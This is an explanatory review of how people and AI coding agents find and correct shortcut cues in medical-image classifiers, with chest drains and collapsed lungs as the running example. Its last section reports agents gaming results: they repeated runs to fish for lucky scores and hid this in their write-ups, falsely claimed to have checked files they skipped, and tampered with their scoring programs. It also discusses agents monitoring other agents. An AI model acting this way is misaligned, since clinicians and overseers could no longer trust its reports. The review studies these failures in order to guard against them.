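*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes MoPaDi, a tool that makes counterfactual images of real tissue. It shifts an image's internal features towards another diagnosis and turns the result back into a picture. In one test, a model predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic trait of some bowel cancers, from microscope slides. Three pathologists compared 52 original images with their edited versions and marked the features they saw in each.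 As the model's score for instability rose, the tissue lost its orderly glands and gained mucus, changes that pathologists already associate with the trait.

The edited images also changed colour in ways that reflected differences between laboratories, which made the team suspect that the model was using the stain. To check, they made versions with only the new stain and others with only the new tissue structure. When edits raised the model's score, the structure accounted for a median of 7.4 points of the change and the stain for 1.1, on the scale the model used before converting scores to probabilities. The method cannot separate stain from structure perfectly, but the stain seems to have contributed little.

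The visible colour change is an encouraging sign that such images can draw attention to an unexpected cue. The pathologists' survey is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planted a shortcut, the pathologists chose from a prepared list of tissue features relevant to the diagnosis, and a feature counted as present if even one pathologist marked it. A specialist could not easily set up the tool herself, since each new dataset needs its own image generator, and the team trained its generators on four or eight data-centre graphics cards.

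Google researchers have used a similar tool, StylEx, on retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye and chest X-rays. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes how StylEx automatically finds and displays the features that most influence a classifier, so that experts can suggest explanations for them. The review notes that social and cultural factors can complicate these explanations and recommends involving experts from several disciplines. For instance, a doctor may recognise a change in a blood vessel but not know why a particular group of patients wears more eye make-up.

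The best evidence that specialists can name unplanned cues comes from DeGrave and colleagues' *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2025). The team generated counterfactual images for five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes and asked dermatologists to describe what had changed. The dermatologists identified features they use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. They also identified the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not determine the diagnosis. The dermatologists relied on engineers to build the image generators and choose the comparisons. The audit could not show how many cues they missed, because nobody had a complete list of the cues the classifiers used.

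## Which interface designs help users find and describe failures?

Several research teams have built software that does part of the work engineers did for the dermatologists in DeGrave's audit. The designs differ in what users see and do, and the researchers measured different things.

| Design | What the user sees | What the user does | Who took part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
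| Errors beside correct answers | Images of one class that the model got right and wrong | Describes what the wrong ones contain | 26 people recruited online | Worst-group accuracy after retraining |
| Error groups | 20 images from a group formed by software | Describes where the model fails | 15 computer-science students | Whether the model really does worse there |
| Corrected explanations | An image with a box around what the model supposedly used | Confirms or moves the box | 713 people recruited online | Overlap with the right area |
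| Written specification | A written critique of what the model uses | Describes each class in words | 18 people with a data-science background, who only judged the output | Worst-group accuracy and agreement with the critiques |
| Data editing | Charts of which patients are scarce | Generates and edits patient records | 35 healthcare experts | Representation and accuracy |
| Importance charts | How much each variable affected predictions | Explores the data and answers questions | 23 data scientists | Behaviour, answers and interviews |

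Only the data-editing study recruited healthcare experts, and their task was not to find a shortcut.

### Describing errors in words

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam et al., 2024) presents an interface for users who can see that a model makes mistakes but don't know why. The model uses features from CLIP, an image-and-text model, and training adjusts only its final layer. After a first round of training, the user sees validation images of one class, with the model's correct answers on the left and its errors on the right. Because the images share a true label, any consistent difference between the two sides may point to a cue the model relies on. The user then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it."

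CLIP scores how closely each image matches a user's phrase, and images that score above a threshold count as matches. The interface separates these from the other images so the user can check whether CLIP applied the phrase correctly. It also gives the phrase an error score by averaging the share of the tested model's errors that match the phrase and the share of its correct answers that do not, subtracting 0.5, and doubling the result.

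In the invented chest-drain archive, the drain detector misses 40 collapsed lungs and finds 160. Suppose a phrase matches 30 of the missed cases (75%) and does not match 128 of the found cases (80%). The average is 77.5%, so the error score is 0.55. A phrase unrelated to the errors would score about 0, and one that matched every missed case and no found case would score 1. If the score is low, the user can reword the phrase or try another idea.

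Clarify then automatically uses the phrase to split the training images of that class into two subsets, and retrains the final layer to reduce whichever subset's average loss is larger at the time. The model can then no longer do well by classifying treated patients correctly and untreated ones poorly. Nobody has to collect new images or label each image for the cue.

Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 people who had some programming experience but were not required to know anything about machine learning. The participants worked on Waterbirds, in which the background is a cue for the type of bird, and CelebA, in which gender is a cue for blond hair. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

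| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Equal weight for each class | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| With the cue labelled in every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

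The reported average gain in worst-group accuracy was 17.1%, but the gain depends heavily on the dataset and the comparison. Compared with ordinary training, it was 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 on CelebA. Much of the CelebA gain was possible without user input, since giving both classes equal weight raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. On Waterbirds, the average participant's correction also reduced average accuracy by 11.9 points.

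The researchers helped participants by assigning them the class with the most errors in each dataset. The results also use the phrase from each participant that led to the highest worst-group accuracy, which can't be identified without labels for the cue. A specialist without those labels would have to choose a phrase by its error score.

Higher worst-group accuracy does not show that a participant found the cue. On CelebA, the model often failed to recognise blond men as blond, but only four of the 26 phrases that produced the best worst-group accuracy mentioned men. Others included "smiles", "pink" and "glasses". The phrases with the best error scores are better evidence that participants found the cue, because at least nine participants had written "men" or "males". Participants also noticed that the model misclassified some lighter and darker shades of blond, which the researchers had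 not known.

The team then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They found 31 groups of images on which a model did badly. For example, it recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed them on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. They compared this with Bias-to-Text, which automatically suggests keywords for a model's errors. The researchers' phrase was never its top suggestion and was among its top ten for only five of the 31 classes. Retraining with its top suggestions slightly lowered accuracy on the groups those suggestions described, from 45.2% to 44.3%. These results favour keeping a person involved, although the people here were the system's designers.

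Clarify needs examples in which the cue fails. With the drain archive, a radiologist would see 160 correctly classified X-rays with drains beside 40 misclassified ones without. If the hospital had collected X-rays only from treated patients, there would be no errors to compare. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues skipped classes with accuracy above 80% because those classes might contain too few errors. The drain detector gets exactly 80% of collapsed lungs right, so that class would just have met their cutoff.

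The prompt is also poorly suited to the drain example, because it asks what the failed images contain and these X-rays are alike in lacking a drain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP covers medical images poorly, so it may not recognise what a radiologist describes. Some of their participants found only very conspicuous cues or gave descriptions too general to use.

### Grouping the errors automatically

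A model may fail on one class for several reasons, which are hard to tell apart in a single panel of errors. Error-grouping tools, also called slice discovery methods, cluster images so that each group ideally contains one kind of failure, as Oakden-Rayner's team did with X-rays of collapsed lungs. A person still has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people describe such groups correctly. The researchers trained a model to detect everyday objects, such as giraffes and broccoli, without planting any cues. Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, grouped images on which the model did badly. Other groups were random selections of errors, included for comparison. Fifteen computer-science students with machine-learning experience each saw 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote down where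 they thought the model failed.

The researchers then looked for more images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of that object in general. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions this way. Students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time with random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

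Students' descriptions were no more reliable when they fitted most of the images in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups that the two tools made. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the tools select the model's errors, so a group can misrepresent how the model does on similar images.

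To tell whether a model fails more often on one kind of image, a radiologist must count the images it got right as well as those it got wrong. Suppose the model missed 40 of the 200 collapsed lungs in the drain archive, and 30 of those 40 came from a portable scanner. A tool might put those 30 in one group, and the radiologist might blame the scanner. But if 150 of the 200 collapsed lungs came from that scanner, the model missed 20% of those and 20% of the others.

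The three students who described each group also often disagreed. For 75% of the groups made by the two tools, at least one description differed from the others, and for 30%, all three differed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss these alternatives, but a specialist working alone would have only her own description.

Later evaluations have not settled whether the tools lead users to true descriptions. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four machine-learning practitioners which of two tools they preferred, on criteria such as coherence and user experience. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that a design choice made its groups more homogeneous, but Johnson's results suggest that homogeneity is a poor guide to correctness. *SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to medical models that outline structures in images.

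Grouping may be least useful for cues that people cannot see. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that a model's features can suppress the image irregularities that cause the model's errors. When this happens, clustering those features will not reveal the irregularities. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that the evaluation data limit what any such tool can find, because rare failures may not form a recognisable group. Like Clarify, these tools need data from patients for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

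### Testing a guess straight away

Several of Johnson's participants wanted to see how the model did on other images that fitted their description. Some newer tools allow this. The one in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) is designed to collect every example that matches a user's description, including those the model got right. The radiologist would need to compare those with the failures before blaming the portable scanner.

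*VISLIX* (2025) describes a user who noticed snow in some of the images while examining a car detector. The user typed "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted a slider that controlled which images counted as matches. On the matching images, the detector had five false alarms and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies that it found only three of 11 cars. This is weak evidence that the detector fails in snow, because 11 cars is a very small sample and a user who can move the slider after seeing the results may stop where they best support that guess.

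Johnson and colleagues propose showing users examples that contradict their guess, because people tend to look only for examples that support it, but their study did not test this feature. For the drain detector, the contradicting examples would be untreated collapsed lungs that it found and treated ones that it missed. The invented archive contains neither, which would be strong evidence for the radiologist's suspicion.

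### Correcting the model's explanations

A user can also correct the model's explanations instead of describing its errors. She sees what supposedly influenced a prediction and marks anything that should not have, and the software retrains the model to rely on it less. This could work even if every prediction is correct. But it requires an accurate explanation and a user who recognises the problem, and people who had not been told about possible shortcuts failed to detect them with heat maps.

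*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani et al., 2026) examined whether the order of good and bad explanations affects people's corrections. Its two experiments had 359 and 354 participants, recruited online. Each participant saw blurred photographs with a box around the area where a model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real model, so the researchers could control when the mistakes appeared.

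The order in which participants saw the model's mistakes made little difference. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered an average of 75% to 76% of the face, whether the model seemed to improve, get worse or stay the same. People who saw more mistakes early on agreed slightly less with the model's wrong boxes on difficult images. The second experiment divided the work into two sessions with a supposed model update in between, and average coverage in the second session was 78% in all three groups.

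Corrections were less accurate when the model's box was wrong. In the first experiment, coverage was 69% for those images and 80% for images where the box was already right. The task itself explains part of this gap, because confirming a correct box gave a perfect score, and few people can place a box perfectly by hand in six seconds.

The result is encouraging for tasks in which users know which part of an image the model should use. However, the study used faces, which everyone can recognize, and participants did not have to work out why a model relied on the wrong area. A radiologist could move a box from a side marker to the lung just as easily, but a box could not separate a collapsed lung from a drain lying across it.

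Other systems let users make different kinds of corrections. *MEDebiaser* (2025) shows physicians explanations of individual predictions and lets them correct biases before training resumes. The paper notes that many earlier tools were too technical for physicians. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark concepts that a model should not use. Their instructions explain shortcuts with the example of wolves and snow, so they are alerted to the problem before they start. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lets a person accept or reject edited images for retraining, although a second network makes these decisions in most of its experiments.

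### Turning a written description into image checks

Correcting explanations one by one takes time that doctors rarely have. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn et al., CVPR 2026) uses a general-purpose model that can read both images and text to do most of this work. The expert only writes a short description of how to recognise each class.

The system first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts often make images easy to classify. It produces a heat map for each and divides the highlighted pixels into several areas. The general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the image, the areas, the correct label and the expert's description. It explains whether each area is relevant, and a second request converts this explanation into a yes or no. Retraining then penalises the classifier if small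 changes in the irrelevant areas affect its predictions.

One test used knee X-rays with added hospital tags, which appeared on 50% of the healthy knees in the training data and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points without reducing overall accuracy. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy more but reduced overall accuracy and required someone to label which images had tags. Koebler's system also raised worst-group accuracy on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured bandages were a cue for benign lesions.

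The choice of general-purpose model matters. Of the knee X-ray areas that GPT-4o classified as irrelevant, 87% contained part of a tag, compared with 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Using GPT-5 raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points, but results varied enough between training runs that its advantage over GPT-4o could be chance.

Eighteen people with a data-science background who were familiar with medical imaging reviewed the system's output. They agreed with its choice of irrelevant areas in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. These results don't show how well a doctor could use the system. The researchers supplied the class descriptions, and they acknowledge that experts may struggle to put into words what they have learned by experience. GPT-4o could not judge which part of a knee mattered, so it flagged only the tags on knee images. Because the system works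 with areas of an image, it would also have trouble with a drain over a lung or a difference in contrast.

### Healthcare experts who edited the data

In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) gave a more active role to 35 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers who had experience with diabetic patients. The participants used an application built around 4,303 patient records and a model that predicted type 2 diabetes with 93% accuracy. Their task was to reduce representation bias, which means that the data contain too few patients of some kinds.

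For each variable, the application showed how many patients fell into each category and how accurate the model was for them. It also calculated a representation rate, which is a category's size divided by that of the largest category. If a dataset had 500 mild cases and 150 moderate ones, the rate for moderate cases would be 0.3. The participants chose which categories to enlarge, and software generated artificial records for those categories. The participants could then edit or delete implausible records and retrain the model, as often as they liked within 30 minutes.

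Representation improved for 31 of the 35 participants, and 24 raised the model's accuracy, by an average of 2.1%. Nobody reduced it, but the application displayed the expected accuracy before retraining and let users undo their changes. The participants' average accuracy was also about 1.3% higher than that of an automatic method without expert input.

Subject knowledge seems to have helped. Physicians improved representation more than nurses and other staff did, and people with more than five years of experience with diabetic patients did better than those with less. Participants who raised accuracy had focused more of their edits on diagnostic measurements, which the software often generated badly. The study had no comparison group without medical training, so it cannot show how much of the success depended on that training.

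Adding records for an underrepresented group does not necessarily remove a shortcut. If a hospital generates the new records from existing ones, they may contain the same spurious correlation. Experts' edits could even strengthen it. One participant corrected records that combined a low body mass index with high blood pressure, because thin patients generally have lower blood pressure. Correlations between variables increased after the participants' edits. Bhattacharya and colleagues think the stronger correlations may reflect real patients better, but someone looking for a shortcut needs the records of unusual patients that such edits remove.

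### Data scientists who trusted or dismissed a tool

Training in data science does not guarantee that people use these interfaces well either. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists, none recruited as domain experts. The participants explored Titanic passenger data with SHAP, a tool that calculates how much each variable raised or lowered a prediction.

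Novices based their understanding on SHAP's charts and seldom checked them against the data. One concluded from a chart that men on the Titanic had been more likely to survive than women, when the opposite was true, and then used this to interpret the prediction for another passenger. Someone who knew the ship's history would have noticed the mistake.

Experts began with a hypothesis about the data and used SHAP mainly to check it, which seems a better way to look for shortcuts. But many dismissed the tool too readily. When a problem in the data or the model made a chart look strange, several blamed SHAP, and only two correctly identified the source. Novices scored slightly higher than experts on ten questions about the data and model (81% compared with 74%), probably because they had studied the charts more closely.

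A doctor who uses such a tool might start from a hypothesis, as the experts tended to, but be unfamiliar with the charts, as the novices were. Naqvi's study cannot show which of these would matter more.

### Which features have evidence behind them

None of these studies measured the effect of removing just one interface feature, so the evidence for each feature is indirect. Showing errors beside correct answers has the best support. Clarify's participants described real failures within minutes, and Sixt's participants mostly recognised what a model used from a simple grid of images sorted by score. A radiologist discovered the real drain shortcut by reviewing a model's errors.

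There is also support for asking users to name the cue, because this produces a claim that someone can check. Asking alone is risky, since Johnson's participants named a suspected failure every time and were wrong in about half of the cases the researchers could check. That error rate is the main argument for letting users test their guesses immediately. Clarify's participants could test theirs and often revised their phrases, but no study has compared the same interface with and without the test.

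Automatic grouping helped computer-science students when they used Domino. It is plausible but not established that specialists would benefit from grouping, or from correcting explanations, writing specifications or seeing counterexamples. Conversational interfaces might also help. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares an assistant that answers questions about a model with a dashboard of charts, but only five of its ten participants provided usable data.

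A specialist can reproduce the supported features without special software if her platform returns a prediction for each image. Code-free platforms report scores by diagnosis, not by suspected cue, so she has to make the comparison herself. She could put the images of collapsed lungs that the model missed in one folder and those it found in another, write down what seems to differ, and count how often it appears in each folder.

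## What changes when an AI coding agent builds the model?

A coding agent can do this sorting and counting for the specialist, and can also write and train the model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio et al., 2026) describes a prototype for clinicians who want to delegate the whole job. Most of the team works in radiology at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. The agent is Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. It runs its code, looks at the result and revises the code, whereas the o3 model in Shuchami's hip-fracture study wrote one script.

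### From a request to a trained model

The clinician first discusses the problem with the agent, which at this stage can inspect the data but not train a model. The agent is instructed to point out methodological problems, such as too few patients, and to suggest sound alternatives. It sometimes did this. For example, when a clinician asked for a model to outline the chambers of the heart on chest X-rays, the agent explained that the chambers' boundaries are hard to see and recommended judging the model mainly on its outline of the whole heart.

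The agent then turns the request into a structured specification that lists the task, the clinical aim, the kind of error to avoid most and the performance measures, including the primary metric. After the clinician checks and approves the specification, the agent works alone. It had a first version running after a median of 17 to 19 minutes, excluding time spent waiting for the clinician's replies.

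The agent then revises the code in up to 30 rounds. In each round it makes one change, trains the model for up to half an hour and measures the primary metric on the validation data. It keeps the change only if the metric improves. It separates training and validation data by patient where the dataset identifies patients, and it has no access to the test set until the rounds are over. It then runs the chosen model on the test images and writes a plain-language user guide and a table with one row per image.

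Zhao and colleagues had an AI coding agent build models for 12 tasks. One task was to detect wrist fractures when only 5% of the training images had boxes marking them. The agent trained a detector on those images, used its most confident predictions as extra boxes, and trained again. In another task, distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles, the agent raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.942.

Withholding the test set matters more with an agent, because 30 rounds give it 30 chances to get a high validation score by luck. Suppose retraining an identical model changes its validation AUROC at random, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 30 such models will score about 0.02 above their average without being any better, which a fresh test set would reveal.

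Testing on held-out images would not reveal a cue that the training, validation and test images all share. The agent keeps any change that raises the primary metric. In the invented chest-drain archive, a change that made the model rely more on drains could raise it, as could one that made the model better at analysing the lung. The melanoma model may be a real case. Its images came from ISIC 2019, a collection in which G-AUDIT found that image size and year of collection carried information about the diagnosis. The clinician asked only that the model miss as few melanomas as possible, so some of the improvement could come from traces of a camera or clinic. The study does not report a check for this.

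### The chest-drain request

One task was to detect collapsed lungs with a model trained on ChestX-ray14, the dataset in which Oakden-Rayner had found the drain shortcut. In this task, a clinician did recognise that drains might mislead the model and asked the agent to reduce the model's dependence on them.

ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset that provides them for some of the images. The clinician agreed. On held-out images, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate, so all its errors were false positives. The agent then used it to label the remaining images.

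It then changed how the collapsed-lung model trained. It balanced the four combinations of drain and diagnosis, which made drains a weaker predictor of a collapsed lung. It added a small network that predicts drains from the model's internal features and reversed that network's training signal, as Brown's team did with age, to make drains harder to detect from those features. It also used two general techniques that discourage overconfident predictions. One blends pairs of images and their labels, and the other replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.

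| Measure | Without the drain request | With the drain request |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with drains, internal test | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Share of false positives that had a drain, internal test | 40% | 19% |
| Drain-free AUROC, SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| Drain-free AUROC, VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Drain-free AUROC, Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

An ordinary correlation between a model's output and drains would be misleading, because even a model that looks only at the lung will flag many patients with drains. A partial correlation removes the part that the diagnosis explains. If s is the model's output, d the presence of a drain and y the true diagnosis, it is

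(r_sd − r_sy × r_dy) / √((1 − r_sy²)(1 − r_dy²)),

where each r is the ordinary correlation between two of the three. In the invented archive, the lung model's output has a correlation of 0.75 with the diagnosis and 0.56 with drains, and drains have a correlation of 0.75 with the diagnosis. Since 0.75 × 0.75 is also 0.56, the partial correlation is 0. For the drain detector in that example it is 1. A fall from 0.53 to 0.07 therefore means that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the drain had come to make little difference to the model's output.

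The second row of the table shows the share of wrongly flagged patients who had a drain (19% after the correction), not the share of patients with drains who were wrongly flagged. The agent's user guide gives 16% as the share to expect if drains played no role, so drains presumably appeared in about 16% of the images without a collapsed lung. On that basis, a drain made a false alarm 3.5 times as likely before the correction and 1.2 times as likely afterwards.

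The paper also reports that "drain-absent attributable" false negatives fell from 84% to 32%. These percentages could be the share of missed collapsed lungs that had no drain, or the share of collapsed lungs without a drain that the model missed. The sensitivities in the user guide fit both readings.

Drain-free AUROC uses only images without a drain, so a model cannot raise it by detecting drains. It improved in every cohort, by almost 0.2 in Nagoya. This is the most important result in the table for the patients the model is meant to help.

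The user guide shows why a clinician still has to read what the agent writes. It recommends the model for rapid triage in emergency departments and intensive care. At the default threshold, the model's sensitivity is about 60% overall and 68% in patients without a drain, so it misses roughly a third of untreated collapsed lungs. According to the guide, this threshold favours specificity because a missed collapsed lung is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity. A doctor can notice this contradiction without knowing any machine learning.

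Sensitivity was 55% in patients who already had a drain, whereas a drain shortcut would have raised it. The training may have overcorrected, or treated lungs may have partly re-expanded, leaving less for the model to detect. The guide warns that nobody has validated the model for these patients.

### What the clinician contributed

The clinician had a suspicion but no labels to test it with. The agent made the test possible by supplying a detector, new training code and measurements on several hospitals' images. With an agent's help, specialists may now be able to run other tests that used to require an engineer, such as the one Brown's team ran, if they can describe them.

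But the clinician had to be the one to suspect drains, which are the best-known shortcut in chest radiology. The study doesn't show whether the clinician would have suspected a less famous cue, or whether the agent would have mentioned drains unprompted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even experienced clinicians can struggle to detect some shortcuts, including those that come from how a hospital acquires or labels its images. They suggest that agents could systematically analyse a model's reliance on shortcuts before development starts, but they did not test this.

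The measurements also depend on the agent's drain detector, which supplied the drain labels in every cohort. If it missed a type of drain common in Nagoya, some of the "drain-free" images there would contain drains, and neither the training nor the evaluation would account for them. Zhao and colleagues checked the detector on labelled images from ChestX-ray14 but did not verify its labels by hand elsewhere. A radiologist could verify the labels on a few hundred images in an afternoon.

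The drain request may not account for all of the improvement in AUROC, because the two techniques against overconfidence can help a model at new hospitals whatever cues it uses. The partial correlation measures the model's dependence on drains directly, so it is better evidence that the correction worked as intended.

The clinician's model and CLEAR, an existing chest X-ray foundation model with a reputation for resisting shortcuts, had comparable drain-free AUROCs, but CLEAR's output depended more on drains. The clinician's model was better at locating collapsed lungs on all five datasets used for this comparison, although two of them had only 75 and 18 images. On one dataset, the strongest point of its heat map fell inside the marked area 17.8 times as often as expected by chance.

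Six clinicians tried the system through a website and completed a questionnaire. All six found communication efficient and agreed that the agent understood their clinical goals. Three said the models would need extensive external testing before clinical use. The study did not give them a model with a hidden shortcut to find, so their answers are not evidence about whether users would notice a faulty model.

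### Can an agent find the cue itself?

Some newer systems look for shortcuts without a person naming them first. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied the same problem of collapsed lungs and drains. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder, as Mu and Chen did for clinical notes, and without any drain labels, a language model flagged the features that looked spurious. They then trained the diagnostic model with a penalty based on how much those features affected its answer. The model could still represent a drain, but relying on one increased its training loss. They report that worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling.

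This goes further than Zhao's experiment because software identified the suspected shortcut. However, the researchers had set up the confounding themselves, and the language model was probably trained on many papers about chest drains, so it may do worse with a less well-known cue.

Fel and colleagues also found that training a model against a cue detector can leave information about the cue in the model, in a form that the detector no longer picks up. Zhao's agent trained its model against such a detector when it reversed the signal from the network that detected drains. If a later test found no sign of drains in the model's features, that would therefore be weak evidence that the information was gone. The partial correlation is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the model's final output.

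Outside medicine, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and suggest superficial patterns that should not matter for the task. Each suggestion comes with a small program that tests whether a text contains the pattern, so a later step can count matches exactly without relying on the language model. The system then edits texts to check whether the pattern changes a classifier's answer.

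*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested an automated search on sound recordings with five planted correlations. The models had learned four of them as shortcuts. The search clearly identified three and described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. These are good results for a small test, and a domain expert could judge the search's output, a list of named sounds.

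Another type of system checks the agent's procedure. *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents divided the work of building models for 20 medical-imaging challenges. Before training, the system summarises the dataset, including the hospital and scanner if the files record them, and notes risks such as images of the same patient appearing on both sides of a data split. Builder agents cannot approve their own results; a separate reviewer agent checks how each one split the data, calculated its score and produced its predictions.

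Such a reviewer could have caught the leakage that gave Jungo and Hewer 80% accuracy on a meaningless label. But it could do its job correctly and still approve a model that only detects drains, since nothing would be wrong with the split, the score or the files. It would catch that model only if someone also asked it to check performance in patients without drains.

### Checking what the agent reports

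Even a well-designed audit helps only if the agent carries it out and describes it accurately. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a better method for training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement of a method that human researchers had recently published, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

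Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. The withheld test set in Zhao's system partly protects against this, because it would expose a score that came from luck. The system has no comparable protection against an agent that exaggerates how carefully it looked for shortcuts.

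Incomplete checking may be the more common problem. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text, then compared each agent's report with a record of what it had opened. The agent skipped some files in two thirds of the runs. In about four out of five of those, it did not tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such false claims as in runs where they covered every file. A radiologist who asks an agent to look through 400 X-rays for drains should therefore not take "I checked all 400" as proof.

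The choice of agent greatly affects how likely cheating is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that calculates the agent's score and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

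Neither Epoch AI nor Gray Swan tested agents that build medical models, so these rates do not measure how often Zhao's system would mislead a clinician. A low cheating rate would also not rule out shortcuts. An agent can follow every instruction honestly and still produce a model that detects drains instead of the disease if the two often occur together in the training data.

A second agent can check the first, but its accuracy depends on how much of the first agent's work it can see. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a language model that looked for data leakage in research done by AI systems. The model was right 45.5% of the time when it had only the final paper, which is about what guessing would achieve, and 80% of the time when it also had the code and logs.

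Checkers have improved quickly since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured the share of errors that language models find in papers evaluating public policies. That share rose from about 30% to 99% in roughly 18 months. The 99% result came in July 2026, on papers that each contained one error. An agent's failure to catch most mistakes in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what a checker can do now.

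Errors in a paper or a program are written down, but a shortcut may leave no trace in the code, because the same correct program will learn to recognize the lung from one set of images and the drain from another. To find a shortcut, the second agent would have to examine the data and run experiments on the model. It may also share the first agent's assumptions. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026), a study of multi-agent clinical systems, cites earlier work in which supervising agents inherited the blind spots of those they supervised. It concludes that oversight needs some signal from outside the agents' conversation.

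A specialist can provide such a signal using the table that Zhao's agent writes at the end, which has one row for each test image. She can add a column for the suspected cue, fill it in herself for a random sample, and compare her entries with the agent's labels. If they agree, she can filter the table to patients without the cue, recalculate the model's sensitivity, and check whether it matches the figure in the agent's report.
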